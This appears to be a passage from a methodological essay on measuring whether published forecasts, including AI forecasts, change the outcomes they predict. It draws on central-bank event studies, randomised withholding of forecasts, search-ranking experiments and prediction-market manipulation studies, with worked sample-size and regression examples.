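Learning is the most familiar route, but it can be hard to tell what people have learned. The pessimists in Andrade and colleagues' survey seem to have taken the Fed's statements as bad news about the economy. Sutherland's evidence suggests that forecasters learn about policy instead. Across 230 changes in central banks' guidance, private forecasters moved their one-year interest-rate forecasts in the intended direction by about 0.05 percentage points on average, but gave no weight to the central banks' own inflation and growth projections when doing so. Campbell and colleagues had interpreted their own evidence from before the financial crisis as showing that forecasters did learn about the economy. An evaluator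 should therefore ask people what they think about the company itself, as well as whether they think the round will close.

People can also follow a forecast that they don't find very convincing. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want their actions to fit the facts but also to be close to what everyone else does. Each person has a private estimate of the facts and sees one public estimate. In equilibrium,

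weight on the public estimate = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

Here a is the precision of the public estimate (one divided by the variance of its error), b is the precision of each private estimate, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much people care about matching others. Suppose the two estimates are equally precise. If people don't care about matching others (r = 0), they give the public estimate half the weight, as its accuracy warrants. If r is 0.8, they give it 1/1.2, or 83%. They know how accurate it is, but they give it extra weight because everyone has seen it, which makes it the best guide to what others will do, and each person relies on it more because the others do. The extra weight also increases the effect of any error in the public estimate.

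Investors in a funding round are in a similar position if the round needs most of them to join. An investor who privately doubts the company may still join after seeing the 80% forecast, because they expect others to.

Morris and Shin mention cases in which errors in public figures seem to have had large effects. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly ones was thought to be making markets too volatile. Some observers blamed faulty data on British earnings for needlessly tight credit in 1998. Neither case proves that people were reacting to each other, because people who trusted the figures too much would have behaved the same way. A better test is to give the same forecast to two groups of investors and tell only one group that everyone else has it. If that group responds more strongly, its members are probably reacting to each other.

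A forecast can affect its outcome through a rule that ties an action to it, even if nobody believes the forecast. Evans proposed that the Fed keep its rate near zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected medium-term inflation rose above 3%. Under that rule, a forecast of 3.1% inflation would trigger a rise in interest rates, which tends to lower inflation and so make the forecast wrong. In December 2012 the FOMC replaced the dates in its interest rate guidance with numerical thresholds for unemployment and inflation.

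A sudden jump in success rates between two close forecasts suggests that customers' software is applying a rule. Companies with forecasts of 74% and 76% should be almost equally good, so if rounds at 76% close far more often, a threshold at 75% is a likely reason. Rules can also affect outcomes without producing a jump. If many funds use different thresholds between 50% and 90%, their combined effect will look like a smooth slope, much like the four extra points of success for every ten points of forecast in the example. Evaluators should also ask customers what their software does with the forecast.

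Fourth, the forecaster or its owner can act on the event directly. Hanke and Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, discuss a Polymarket bet on whether the Fed would leave interest rates unchanged in September. They argue that if members of the Fed's rate-setting committee traded in it, no one could treat its price as an objective probability. They give no evidence that any member did, but they recall two Fed officials who traded extensively in 2020, while the Fed was spending trillions of dollars to support the economy. One had money in funds that owned the kind of mortgage-backed bonds the Fed was buying. This shows that people with power over an outcome can have a stake in it, but not that the stake changed what they did.

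Hanke and Koppl also quote the European Securities and Markets Authority, which called prediction markets "rife with insider trading". An insider who only knows a secret foresees the outcome without causing it, so trading on that secret is not influence in the sense used here. An evaluator has to find out whether the person who profited could also have changed the result.

Hiding a forecast from the public doesn't seal it if the forecaster is an AI agent that can trade, send emails or spend money, because the agent can still act on its own forecast. To seal it, the evaluator also has to take away the agent's means of affecting the event until the outcome is known.

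Finally, a forecast can change the record of an event without changing the event itself. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes how bettors pressured Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, to change a report. On March 10, 2026, he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. People had bet more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about when Iran would strike Israel. Intercepted missiles didn't count, so Fabian's report that a warhead had reached the ground stood to cost some bettors a lot of money. They asked him to correct it, circulated a fake screenshot in which he agreed to, and offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade him. One man, who said the report would cost his side $900,000, threatened his life.

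Fabian didn't agree to change the report. If he had, the market could have recorded a different answer even though the missile landed in the same place, and anyone using the market's answers to score forecasts would have repeated the error. The bettors were people, and Techdirt mentions no AI forecaster, but a company that sells forecasts to traders gives its customers similar stakes in how questions resolve. Evaluators can guard against this by checking outcomes against sources that the question doesn't name, because the named sources are the obvious targets for pressure.

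### Predictions about people's own choices

People may change their behaviour because they know an AI has made a prediction about them, even if they haven't seen the prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people, mostly using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants saw two boxes and could take both or only Box B. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. Participants didn't know the prediction, but they knew the contents could no longer change.

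Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. But people who believe the AI can foresee their choice may reason that those who take only Box B usually find $3 in it.

In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only Box B when they thought an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had decided what went into the box. In the second study, which had 601 participants, 42–45% took only Box B with an AI and 15% with a random generator. Across both studies, mentioning an AI multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). A third study used imagined situations, such as whether to accept a job interview when another employer had tried to predict the decision. The choice equivalent to taking only Box B was made 37% of the time when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an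 AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

None of these studies used a real AI prediction. In the first study, the supposed AI always predicted that people would take only Box B. It was right 41% of the time, whereas the same prediction would have been right for only 26% of the people who saw the wheel. The higher accuracy came from the AI label rather than from any skill at prediction.

The reason people responded this way is less clear. Naito and Shirado suggest that participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. In the paper's model, that reasoning favours taking only Box B if the person thinks the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. But participants in the second study estimated its accuracy at 62–63% on average, and those who took only Box B did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both boxes. Some may have misunderstood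 the game. A few said that they took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict that they would take both, but Box B would have been empty if the AI had predicted that.

The fourth study, in which 201 people played five rounds, is the closest to a forecaster's track record. After each round, participants learned what the AI had predicted and what they had won. Naito and Shirado randomly assigned 100 of them to an AI that always predicted "only Box B" and 101 to an AI that always predicted "both boxes". Between the first round and the last, the overall accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although neither system changed. The improvement came from the "both boxes" group. By the last round, only 30.6% of that group took Box B alone, so the AI's prediction was right for about 69% of them. The participants were adapting to the game, but someone who saw only the accuracy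 figures might have concluded that the AI was learning to predict them.

The participants might have adapted in the same way without any prediction. In the group whose AI always predicted "both boxes", Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone won nothing and had a good reason to switch. In the other group, Box B always held $3, so everyone won at least that much and had less reason to change. Both results would follow if people kept choices that won money and dropped those that didn't. To test this, the study would have needed a group that always found Box B empty but never heard about a prediction.

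Naito and Shirado also argue that the AI's effect survived repeated failures, because 30.6% is still twice the 15.3% who took only Box B with the random generator in the second study. But those people played only one round, so the comparison is weak.

Even if simple learning explains the whole change, the prediction in the fourth study still influenced what people did. It emptied the box, and the empty box led people to do what the AI had predicted. In that case, the study would be an example of a rule that triggers an action, which doesn't require anyone to have faith in the AI.

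Participants in the first two studies changed their behaviour without seeing the prediction, so sealing a forecast may not stop it from affecting the outcome. When the people a forecast is about may learn that it exists, the evaluator should tell the sealed and released groups the same thing about its existence. Otherwise the comparison will mix the effect of seeing the number with the effect of knowing that an AI made a forecast. Measuring the second effect requires a third group that doesn't know about any forecast.

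## Withhold some forecasts at random

An evaluator can measure a forecaster's influence directly by releasing some of its forecasts, sealing the others and comparing the outcomes. The split has to be random, because a company that chooses for itself will probably publish the most newsworthy forecasts or the ones it is surest of, and the events they concern might have turned out differently from the rest anyway. With a random split, the two groups of questions differ only by chance until the release. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the release caused the difference.

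### The procedure

1. Fix the questions, the sources that will settle them and the planned analysis. Exclude any question on which it would be wrong to withhold a forecast, or to publish one.
2. Record all the forecasts with a timestamp. The forecaster gives one probability for the sealed case and one for the released case, without knowing which will apply.
3. Use a random number generator to pick the questions whose forecasts the company will release.
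4. Release those forecasts in the usual way. Keep the others from everyone who could act on them until the questions resolve.
5. Have someone who doesn't know the result of the draw decide how each question resolved. Then compare outcome rates and Brier scores between the two groups.

To prove later that nobody edited a sealed forecast, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of it. This is a short string computed from the forecast, and nobody can work backwards from it to the text. But a probability has only about a hundred likely values, so an outsider could hash them all and look for a match. The evaluator should therefore add a long random string to the forecast before hashing it, and keep that string secret until the question resolves.

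The company should also announce that a lottery decides what it publishes. Otherwise investors may take a missing forecast as a bad one.

Released forecasts that nobody acted on are probably a poor substitute for forecasts withheld at random, since people tend to ignore forecasts that tell them nothing new. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, reject a similar substitute in medicine. Their main example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, fewer of those women fall ill, and a new score fitted to their records will underestimate the danger. The paper proposes a "holdout set", a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score and whom doctors treat as well as they can without one. Patients who had a score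 but no treatment can't replace this group, because they are mostly the ones with low scores.

### What each comparison estimates

In the funding example, forecaster A gives every start-up an 80% chance of closing its round. Rounds close 68% of the time when A's forecast is released and 60% when it is sealed. The eight-point difference estimates A's average influence. The difference in Brier scores, −0.048, estimates the steering term. The results from the sealed group alone show how much A can foresee.

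Because A always forecasts 80%, the two differences carry the same information. When forecasts vary, they can give different results. Suppose A gives 80% to half the start-ups and 40% to the rest, and all of them would have a 60% chance without a forecast. Releasing a 40% forecast lowers the chance to 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 52%. Overall, 60% of rounds close whether forecasts are released or withheld, so comparing outcome rates shows no effect, even though every released forecast moved its event's chance up or down by eight points.

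The Brier scores still show the influence in this case, with an average steering term of −0.032. But they would not show the influence of 50% forecasts, so evaluators need both comparisons. They should compare outcome rates separately for high and low forecasts, and choose the line between high and low before the draw so that they can't try different lines until one gives a striking result.

### How many questions it takes

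Evaluators usually plan an experiment like this for 80% power at the 5% level. That means an 80% chance of detecting the expected effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of questions needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₀(1 − q₀)] / (q₁ − q₀)².

Here q₁ is the outcome rate with release and q₀ the rate without it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. The square brackets hold the random variation in yes-or-no outcomes. For 68% against 60%,

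n = 7.84 × (0.2176 + 0.24) / 0.08² ≈ 560.

The experiment needs about 560 questions in each group, or 1,120 in all. Even then the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 5.6 percentage points. Smaller effects need far more questions, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed. Detecting a rise from 60% to 62% would take about 9,300 in each group.

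A company that makes money from released forecasts may prefer to seal fewer of them. If it seals one in ten, it needs about 320 sealed forecasts and 2,900 released ones for the same statistical power. It needs at least about 290 sealed forecasts no matter how many it releases, because with fewer the sealed rate would be too uncertain.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues study a similar trade-off for hospitals. A larger holdout set makes the next risk score more accurate but leaves more patients without a score today. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a well-chosen holdout policy keeps the total harm from missing and inaccurate scores from growing faster than the population to the power of two-thirds. Eight times as many patients would bring at most roughly four times the harm, or half as much per patient. Large forecasting services should likewise find it easier to experiment than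 small ones.

The formula assumes that questions are independent, which start-ups in the same industry are not. If funding for biotechnology dries up, all the biotechnology rounds suffer together. When the lottery releases or seals whole industries at a time, the evaluator has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per industry and ρ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same industry. With ten start-ups per industry and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45 and each group needs about 810 questions. With a correlation of 0.3, each needs about 2,070. If the lottery instead splits every industry between the two groups, a bad year hits both about equally and mostly cancels out. That is the better design unless forecasts for one company affect others in its industry.

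### An experiment on search results

Researchers have run a closely related experiment on a working prediction system without its owner's help. A search engine's ordering is in effect a prediction of which result the user wants, and people are more likely to click on results near the top. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much a result's position affects clicks, using a browser extension that rearranged search pages at random before the user saw them, for example by swapping the first two results. Over five months, 85 volunteers used it in their everyday searches. The cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

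Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when moved to second. Moving it down two places lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with advertisements or shopping boxes, those boxes and a drop of one place together cut its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, on average, in every arrangement tested. If a search engine had checked any of these orderings against its click data, users would have seemed to agree with it. The experiment could also detect foresight. Google's top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there, so Google's ordering both steered users and reflected something about what they wanted.

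The 19-point fall is a lower bound on Google's performative power over clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also sketch how to use the effect on clicks to estimate the effect on a website's total traffic. In their illustration, 80% of the site's search referrals come from Google, 70% of those come while the site ranks in the top two, and rearrangement can remove about 53% of these clicks. Multiplying the three gives a possible loss of about 30% of the traffic. Likewise, an AI forecast that strongly affects its readers will have little influence on a funding round if few of the investors read it.

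The percentages themselves shouldn't be applied to AI forecasts, because investing in a start-up is a much more serious decision than clicking on a link. The volunteers were also people the researchers had contacted personally, although the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain.

The precautions do carry over to withholding forecasts. The extension hid each page until it had finished rearranging it, so that nobody saw the original order. When a user repeated a search, it showed them the same arrangement again. The researchers discarded the first four days of everyone's data in case people behaved differently while they were aware of taking part. They also kept the changes small. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation of Google, had to stop after a week because the results had become noticeably worse.

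### Changing the published number slightly

Some companies can't withhold forecasts because their customers have paid for them. They could instead add or subtract a few points at random. In the funding example, if A's 80% appears as 85% for half the start-ups and 75% for the others, their rounds will close 70% and 66% of the time, respectively. Dividing the four-point gap by the ten-point difference in the forecasts gives the slope of the response function, 0.4. But detecting a gap that small takes about 2,100 questions in each group, and the result doesn't show what would happen with no forecast.

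Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made random changes of this kind to betting prices. They used Manifold, a site where people bet with a currency that they could, at the time, turn into donations to charity. In each of 817 markets, they bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points, bet enough to lower it by five points, or did nothing. This created a ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets, which was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

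In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars, the gap also shrank but remained when the data ended six days later. Rasooly and Rozzi moved those prices by only four points because their first paper was already circulating and more five-point jumps might have looked suspicious.

The altered prices probably persisted partly because nobody came along to correct them, so their persistence alone doesn't show that traders changed their beliefs. In markets where someone had traded in the day before the bet, the gap fell to 4.9 points within a week, compared with 8.1 points in the quieter markets.

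The experiment also provides almost no evidence about influence on events. Only 46 of the markets had resolved by day 60. Among those, the estimated difference between the raised and lowered groups was 8.6 points, with a standard error of 18 points, so the true effect could have been zero or large in either direction. Many of the questions were about wars, elections and the Oscars, which a bet on Manifold was unlikely to change.

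Detecting an effect on prices takes far fewer questions than detecting an effect on outcomes. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that 849 markets, or about 280 per group, would give them 90% power to detect a three-point difference in price after a week. Detecting a rise in an outcome rate from 60% to 63% with the same power would take about 5,500 questions per group. A market's price today is a good guide to its price next week, so a small change is easier to detect in prices than in outcomes, which can only be yes or no.

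### Leaks and similar models

If sealed forecasts leak, the experiment will underestimate influence. Suppose one in four of A's sealed forecasts reaches investors and has the same effect as an official release. Rounds in the sealed group then close 62% of the time, so the measured gap shrinks from eight points to six, and detecting it takes about 990 questions in each group.

When sealed forecasts leak, it is better to keep every question in the group the lottery assigned it to than to drop the leaked ones, because people are more likely to leak a striking forecast than a dull one. The evaluator then divides the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in the share of forecasts that reached investors. Here 100% of released forecasts and 25% of sealed ones reached investors, so the corrected estimate is 6 / 0.75 = 8 points. This works only if the evaluator has a good estimate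 of how many forecasts leaked, for example from access logs or from asking investors afterwards what they saw.

A user who can't see a sealed forecast may be able to get nearly the same one by asking a similar model. This shrinks the gap between the groups even if the sealed forecast never leaks, just as it does when rival companies publish the same forecast.

Rasooly and Rozzi found weak evidence of this. When the same question also appeared on Metaculus, which gave traders another probability to consult, the gap after a week was 5.3 points, versus 7.7 for other questions. The difference could be chance (p = 0.096), and Metaculus may choose questions that attract more attention.

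Rival companies can agree to seal their forecasts on the same questions, but anyone can still ask a general-purpose model. An evaluator can at least ask those models the sealed questions and record how close their answers are to the sealed forecasts. Where they are nearly identical, a small difference between the sealed and published groups is weak evidence that the forecasts have no influence.

### Effects that spill over

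A forecast about one company can also affect another. Suppose investors have a fixed amount of money, and each released 80% forecast draws some of it away from start-ups whose forecasts are sealed. Release might then raise a start-up's chance of success from 60% to 64%, while the chance for those with sealed forecasts falls to 56%. The experiment would find an eight-point gap, but releasing every forecast would leave the overall success rate at 60%. Spillovers can also hide an effect. If a forecast about one bank makes depositors nervous about every bank, banks with sealed forecasts suffer too, and the gap understates the effect.

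Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explicitly require that there be no such effects when inferring a platform's power from an experiment on individual users. If there are, the effect of changing what one person sees may not predict the effect of changing what everyone sees. The condition is plausible for web searches, because people rarely watch each other's clicks, but much less plausible for investors or depositors.

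The usual remedy is to release or seal forecasts for whole groups of questions that might affect each other, such as all the start-ups in a region or an industry. This keeps most spillovers within a group, but it requires the larger samples described above. To measure the spillovers as well, the evaluator can release 20% of the forecasts in some regions and 80% in others. If start-ups with sealed forecasts do worse in the regions with more releases, those with released forecasts are probably taking money from them.

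If every region is connected, researchers can randomize by week instead, releasing all forecasts in some weeks and none in others. The gaps between releases need to be long enough for the effects of one to fade before the next. Rasooly and Rozzi took a simpler precaution and left closely related markets out of their sample. Their estimates barely changed when they also dropped the most closely related of the remaining markets.

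### Events that are too rare or too large

Bank failures are hard to study this way because they are rare. If publishing a forecast doubled a bank's chance of failing from 1% to 2%, the experiment would need about 2,300 banks in each group to detect the difference. A presidential election is even harder to study because a single election can't be in both groups.

One option is to release the forecast to a random half of its users and compare their behavior with that of the other half. This can show whether seeing an 80% forecast makes an investor more likely to join a funding round, and it needs only one company if there are enough investors. Estimating the effect on the company's chance of success also requires a model of how the investors' decisions combine. If nine large investors have already joined, persuading a tenth matters a great deal when the round needs ten, but may not matter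 at all when it needs only three.

The evaluator can also release a forecast at a random hour within a given week and check whether withdrawals or share prices change just afterwards. A random hour is unlikely to coincide with other news. Each release gives only one observation, so the evaluator has to repeat this across many forecasts. This method captures only effects that appear within hours or days.

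### What it is acceptable to withhold or alter

If a forecast warns of a flood and people would have time to leave, nobody should withhold it to create a control group. The case is less clear when nobody knows whether publication helps. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that holdout sets look ethically doubtful, but argue that refusing to use them is often worse, because without one the risk score gets less accurate for every patient, whereas a holdout set confines the harm to its members. This argument is about total harm, and it doesn't offer much to a woman in the holdout set who develops pre-eclampsia that a score would have helped to prevent. A hospital should therefore at least tell patients about the policy and keep the set as small as it can.

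In the bank example, publishing is the dangerous choice. An evaluator who thinks an 80% forecast could start a run should not publish it to find out. Excluding such questions makes the experiment safer but less informative, because it never tests the forecasts most likely to have a large influence. The final report should therefore list the excluded questions.

A company that alters its forecasts at random, publishing 85% when its forecaster said 80%, is telling its customers something it doesn't believe. It could warn them that its figures include a random shift of up to five points, but the warning may change how they respond. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports an experiment in which managers made too little use of market prices when they merely suspected manipulation, and chose worse policies even when there was none.

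A company can give the evaluator random differences in its published numbers without misrepresenting its forecasts. If it publishes forecasts in steps of ten percentage points, it can round 75% up to 80% or down to 70% at random. If two runs of the same system give 76% and 84%, it can choose one at random to publish.

### Replaying a simulated world

A simulation can run the same event twice, with and without a particular change. The Forecasting Research Institute does this in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) with Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. The forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60 and predicts what will have happened by later turns. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the altered game continue and score the forecasts against its outcome. In their trials, they switched one civilization's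 government to a republic or gave it 500 extra gold.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether a model was reacting only to the wording of a conditional question. When they gave Claude Opus 4.5 conditional wording with no real change behind it, its Brier score was 0.165, close to the 0.169 it scored without the wording. With the real change of government, the score rose to 0.360, so the wording alone doesn't explain the model's response. They describe these tests as demonstrations rather than a fully powered benchmark.

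They also suggest running each game many times with different random numbers, which would show how often an event happens and not just whether it happened once. An evaluator studying influence could then use 560 runs of the same question in each group instead of 560 different questions, which would remove the problem of rare and unique events.

It is less clear how well these results apply to the real world. Alexander argues that although the real world is harder to forecast than the game, the gap between ordinary and causal forecasts may be similar in both. This is plausible but untested. Across 30 models, scores on the game questions correlated at 0.43 with scores on real ones, so the game measures some of the same skill. But the other civilizations follow fixed rules, and none of them reads the forecasts, so the game can at best show whether a forecaster understands the effects of a change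 somebody else makes, not whether its own predictions change anything.

A simulation of influence needs characters who can read forecasts and respond. Lee and colleagues mention Concordia, a system in which language models play the characters, as a possible future test of whether forecasters can predict behaviour under social pressure. An evaluator could run two copies of a simulation like this and show a forecast to the characters in only one. The difference in outcomes would be the forecast's causal effect on simulated people, who may trust an AI forecast much more or less than real investors do.

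Simpler simulations have a similar limit. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated bets on an election and found that a rich, biased trader could push the price away from its proper value for a time, and for longer when other traders followed the price. But in the model, public opinion drifts at random and the price can't affect it. Smart, Mark and colleagues say the effect of real prediction markets on elections remains unresolved. They could have added such an effect to the model, but they would have had to choose its size themselves.

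Simulations are more reliable for testing the experiment itself. An evaluator can build an influence of eight points into the simulation, leak a quarter of the sealed forecasts and make the start-ups compete for money. If the planned analysis doesn't recover the eight points, the evaluator can fix it before sealing any real forecasts.

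## Measure how beliefs move when a forecast is released

An experiment on outcomes may need a thousand questions or more, and some take months to resolve. If people trade on the event in a market, an evaluator can see much sooner whether releasing a forecast changed their beliefs, by comparing prices just before and after the release. Economists call this an *event study*. Researchers who study central banks usually compare market prices about 10 minutes before an announcement and 20 minutes after it, and attribute the change to the announcement.

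### How economists measure a surprise

The size of an announced change is a poor measure of the news in it, because traders have often guessed most of it already. To address this, Kuttner (2000), in *Monetary Policy Surprises and Interest Rates*, used federal funds futures, contracts whose value depends on the average of the Fed's main interest rate over a calendar month. Before an announcement, their price reflects what traders expect the Fed to do. If the Fed does exactly that, the price doesn't move, so a change in the price measures the *surprise*, the part of the announcement that traders had not expected.

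If the Fed changes its rate on the 10th of a 30-day month, the new rate applies to only 20 of the 30 days in the monthly average, so Kuttner multiplied the change in the futures rate by 30/20.

Kuttner studied 42 changes in the Fed's target rate between June 1989 and February 2000. On average, the yield on two-year government notes rose only 0.18 points that day for each one-point increase in the target. But when Kuttner split each change into its expected and unexpected parts, a one-point unexpected increase raised the yield by 0.61 points, while the expected part had essentially no effect. Similarly, an evaluator who looked at the size of an AI's forecasts but ignored what traders already believed could miss most of the forecaster's effect.

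Kuttner mostly used closing prices, which can also reflect other news from the same day. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2005), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, give the example of September 4, 1992. A very weak employment report at 8:30 that morning convinced traders that the Fed would cut its rate, and they fully expected the cut by the time it came at 11:30. Daily prices give a surprise of −0.22 points, but prices from a half-hour window around the cut give zero. Across all the announcements, surprises explained 12% of the variation in American share prices with daily data and 36% with the half-hour window.

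The rate decision was also only part of the news. On January 28, 2004, the Fed left its rate unchanged, as expected, yet five-year yields jumped a quarter of a percentage point within half an hour. The committee had dropped a phrase about keeping policy loose for "a considerable period", and traders took this to mean it would raise rates sooner.

To find out how many kinds of news the announcements contained, Gürkaynak and colleagues looked at five futures contracts that tracked expected interest rates over the following year. Their statistical test rejected a single common factor behind the contracts' joint movements, but it did not reject two. The "target factor" captures the surprise in the current rate, and the "path factor" captures changes in expected future rates that leave the current rate unchanged. According to Campbell and colleagues, the two factors explain more than 90% of the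 variation in the five contracts' prices. This figure measures how well the factors summarise the price changes, not the share of them that the Fed caused. The path factor mattered most for long-term borrowing, accounting for about nine-tenths of the explainable variation in ten-year yields.

An AI forecast can also give traders new information through both its number and its reasoning. If the market price is 70% and the forecaster publishes 70%, the number is no surprise, but traders might learn from the reasoning about a lawsuit they had missed. An evaluator can separate the effects of the number and the reasoning by publishing only the number for a random half of the forecasts and both for the rest.

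### What the window assumes

*Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks* (Jarociński and Karadi, 2025) states the two usual assumptions: that prices already reflect the available information before the announcement, and that the window is narrow enough to exclude other systematic news.

Casini and McCloskey (2024) point out in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies* that a narrow window doesn't guarantee the second assumption. If a half-hour were short enough to keep other news from affecting prices, the same would be true of every half-hour of the day, and prices would never respond to other news. The method instead needs the surprise to vary much more than everything else that moves prices in the window. A short window helps because the announcement arrives all at once, whereas other news arrives gradually.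 Leaks hurt because they cause prices to reflect part of the announcement before its release. Casini and McCloskey suggest using periods with no announcement to estimate how much prices move anyway.

A window can also be too short. In Gürkaynak and colleagues' data, half-hour measures explained 98% of the variation in one-hour measures for the target factor but only 83% for the path factor, probably because traders need longer to digest a statement than a number.

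Small prediction markets are slower still. In the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi used for their betting experiment, the average amount traded in the previous 24 hours was about 25 cents. Such a market may have no trades in half an hour, so the evaluator needs a window of hours or days, and more of the other news will fall within it.

### A procedure for AI forecasts

1. Find a market whose question and deadline match the forecast's, and decide on the length of the window in advance.
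2. Record the forecast, then draw a random release time from the hours when the market is active.
3. Log the release time to the second. If paying customers see the forecast before the public does, use the time at which the first customer could see it.
4. Calculate the surprise, which is the forecast minus the market price just before release.
5. Regress the price change over the window on the surprise, using many releases. The slope estimates how far the price moves for each point of surprise.
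6. Repeat the calculation for control windows, in which the forecast exists but nobody has seen it.

In this invented example, five start-ups are raising money, and each has a prediction market on whether its funding round will close. The control window is the same half-hour on the previous day. The forecasts and starting prices are the same on both days to keep the arithmetic simple. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

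| Start-up | Forecast | Price before | Surprise | Price change after release | Price change in control window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | +20 | +7 | +1 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | +10 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | 55 | 55 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | −10 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | −20 | −6 | −1 |

Because the surprises average zero, the slope is the sum of surprise times price change, divided by the sum of the squared surprises. For the release windows this is 300 / 1,000 = 0.30, and for the control windows it is 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. Prices were already drifting towards the forecasts a little, perhaps because traders were finding the same information for themselves. Release accounts for the other 0.25, so a 20-point surprise moves the price by about five points. (A real study would need far more than five start-ups.)

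The control windows also reveal an error that comes from using the same starting price to calculate both the surprise and the price change. Suppose the last trade before release happened to be at 57% when most traders thought 60% was right. The surprise is then three points too large, and the price will probably rise three points as it recovers, so even a forecast that everyone ignored would seem to pull the price towards it. Using the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell reduces this error, and the control slope shows roughly how much remains.

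The evaluator has to use the price just before release because many AI forecasters start from the market price. On one set of questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one such system, gives a Brier score of 0.096 for the market price alone and 0.075 for the system when it could see that price. Most of what such a system publishes may be information that traders already have. If the system read the price in the morning and the company releases the forecast in the afternoon, the morning price is out of date.

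Forecast minus price still only approximates the surprise. If the forecaster published 80% last week and the market stayed at 60%, publishing 80% again today counts as a 20-point surprise but gives traders nothing new. For repeated forecasts, the evaluator should subtract the number traders could have predicted instead of the price. That number may be the previous forecast.

Companies tend to publish forecasts when something has just happened, so the news and the forecast reach traders together, as the employment report and the rate cut nearly did in 1992. If the release time is random, other news is as likely to fall in a control window as in a release window. The random delay should be short, though, or the forecast will be out of date by the time anyone sees it.

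Finally, the evaluator should check the price again after a day and after a week. Rasooly and Rozzi's bets still affected prices after 60 days, but in an earlier experiment they mention, the effect of random bets on racehorses seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

### When the window is not clean

Sometimes the evaluator knows only the day on which customers received a forecast, so they can't use a half-hour window. *The Impact of Monetary Policy on Asset Prices* (Rigobon and Sack, 2002) presents a method that works with noisier data and relies on announcement days being more volatile than other days.

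Take a bank with a prediction market on its failure and shares on the stock exchange. The two prices affect each other, and news about the economy affects both, so their ordinary correlation reveals little about what a forecast does. But suppose that on release days the forecast adds volatility to the prediction market, while all the other sources of volatility stay as they were. The forecast must then be responsible for any extra tendency of the two prices to move together. This gives

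effect = (covariance on release days − covariance on other days) / (variance on release days − variance on other days),

where the variance is that of the prediction market's price changes, and the covariance is between those changes and the changes in the share price. Suppose the variance rises from 4 on other days to 20 on release days, and the covariance goes from −3 to −11. The effect is −8 / 16 = −0.5. When a forecast raises the market's probability of failure by one point, the shares fall by 0.5%. A simple regression on release days alone would give −11 / 20 = −0.55, because it mixes in the effects of ordinary news.

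Rigobon and Sack compared days when the Fed's committee met, or its chairman testified to Congress, with the days just before. They describe the event study as the extreme case of their method, in which the announcement is so large that all other influences in the window are negligible. In daily data, those influences were not quite negligible. Their results suggest that event studies had understated the Fed's effect on share prices and overstated its effect on government bond yields.

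As a check, dividing the change in the share price's variance by the change in the covariance should give the same answer. If the share price's variance rises from 9 to 13, this second estimate is 4 / −8 = −0.5, which agrees with the first. The two estimates will usually disagree if the company tends to release forecasts on days with a lot of other banking news, because that news also adds volatility. Choosing the release days at random prevents this.

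### From prices to outcomes

The main limit of all these methods is that a price move shows a change in beliefs, not a change in the event's probability. Suppose a release raises the market price of a bet on a start-up's success from 60% to 65%. Traders may have learned that the company was better than they thought, in which case its chance was 65% all along. They may expect the forecast to attract investors, in which case the forecast has improved the company's chances. Or they may trust the forecaster too much, and the chance is still 60%. A single price can't separate these explanations, but reading two prices together can help to separate some of them.

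A steady price doesn't rule out influence either. In the running example, releasing forecaster A's 80% forecast raises the chance of success from 60% to 68%. If traders know that the release is coming and can guess the number, the price will reach 68% before the release and won't move when the forecast appears. Similarly, Gürkaynak and colleagues point out that markets often react little on the day the Fed changes rates because they have already responded to earlier statements about the change.

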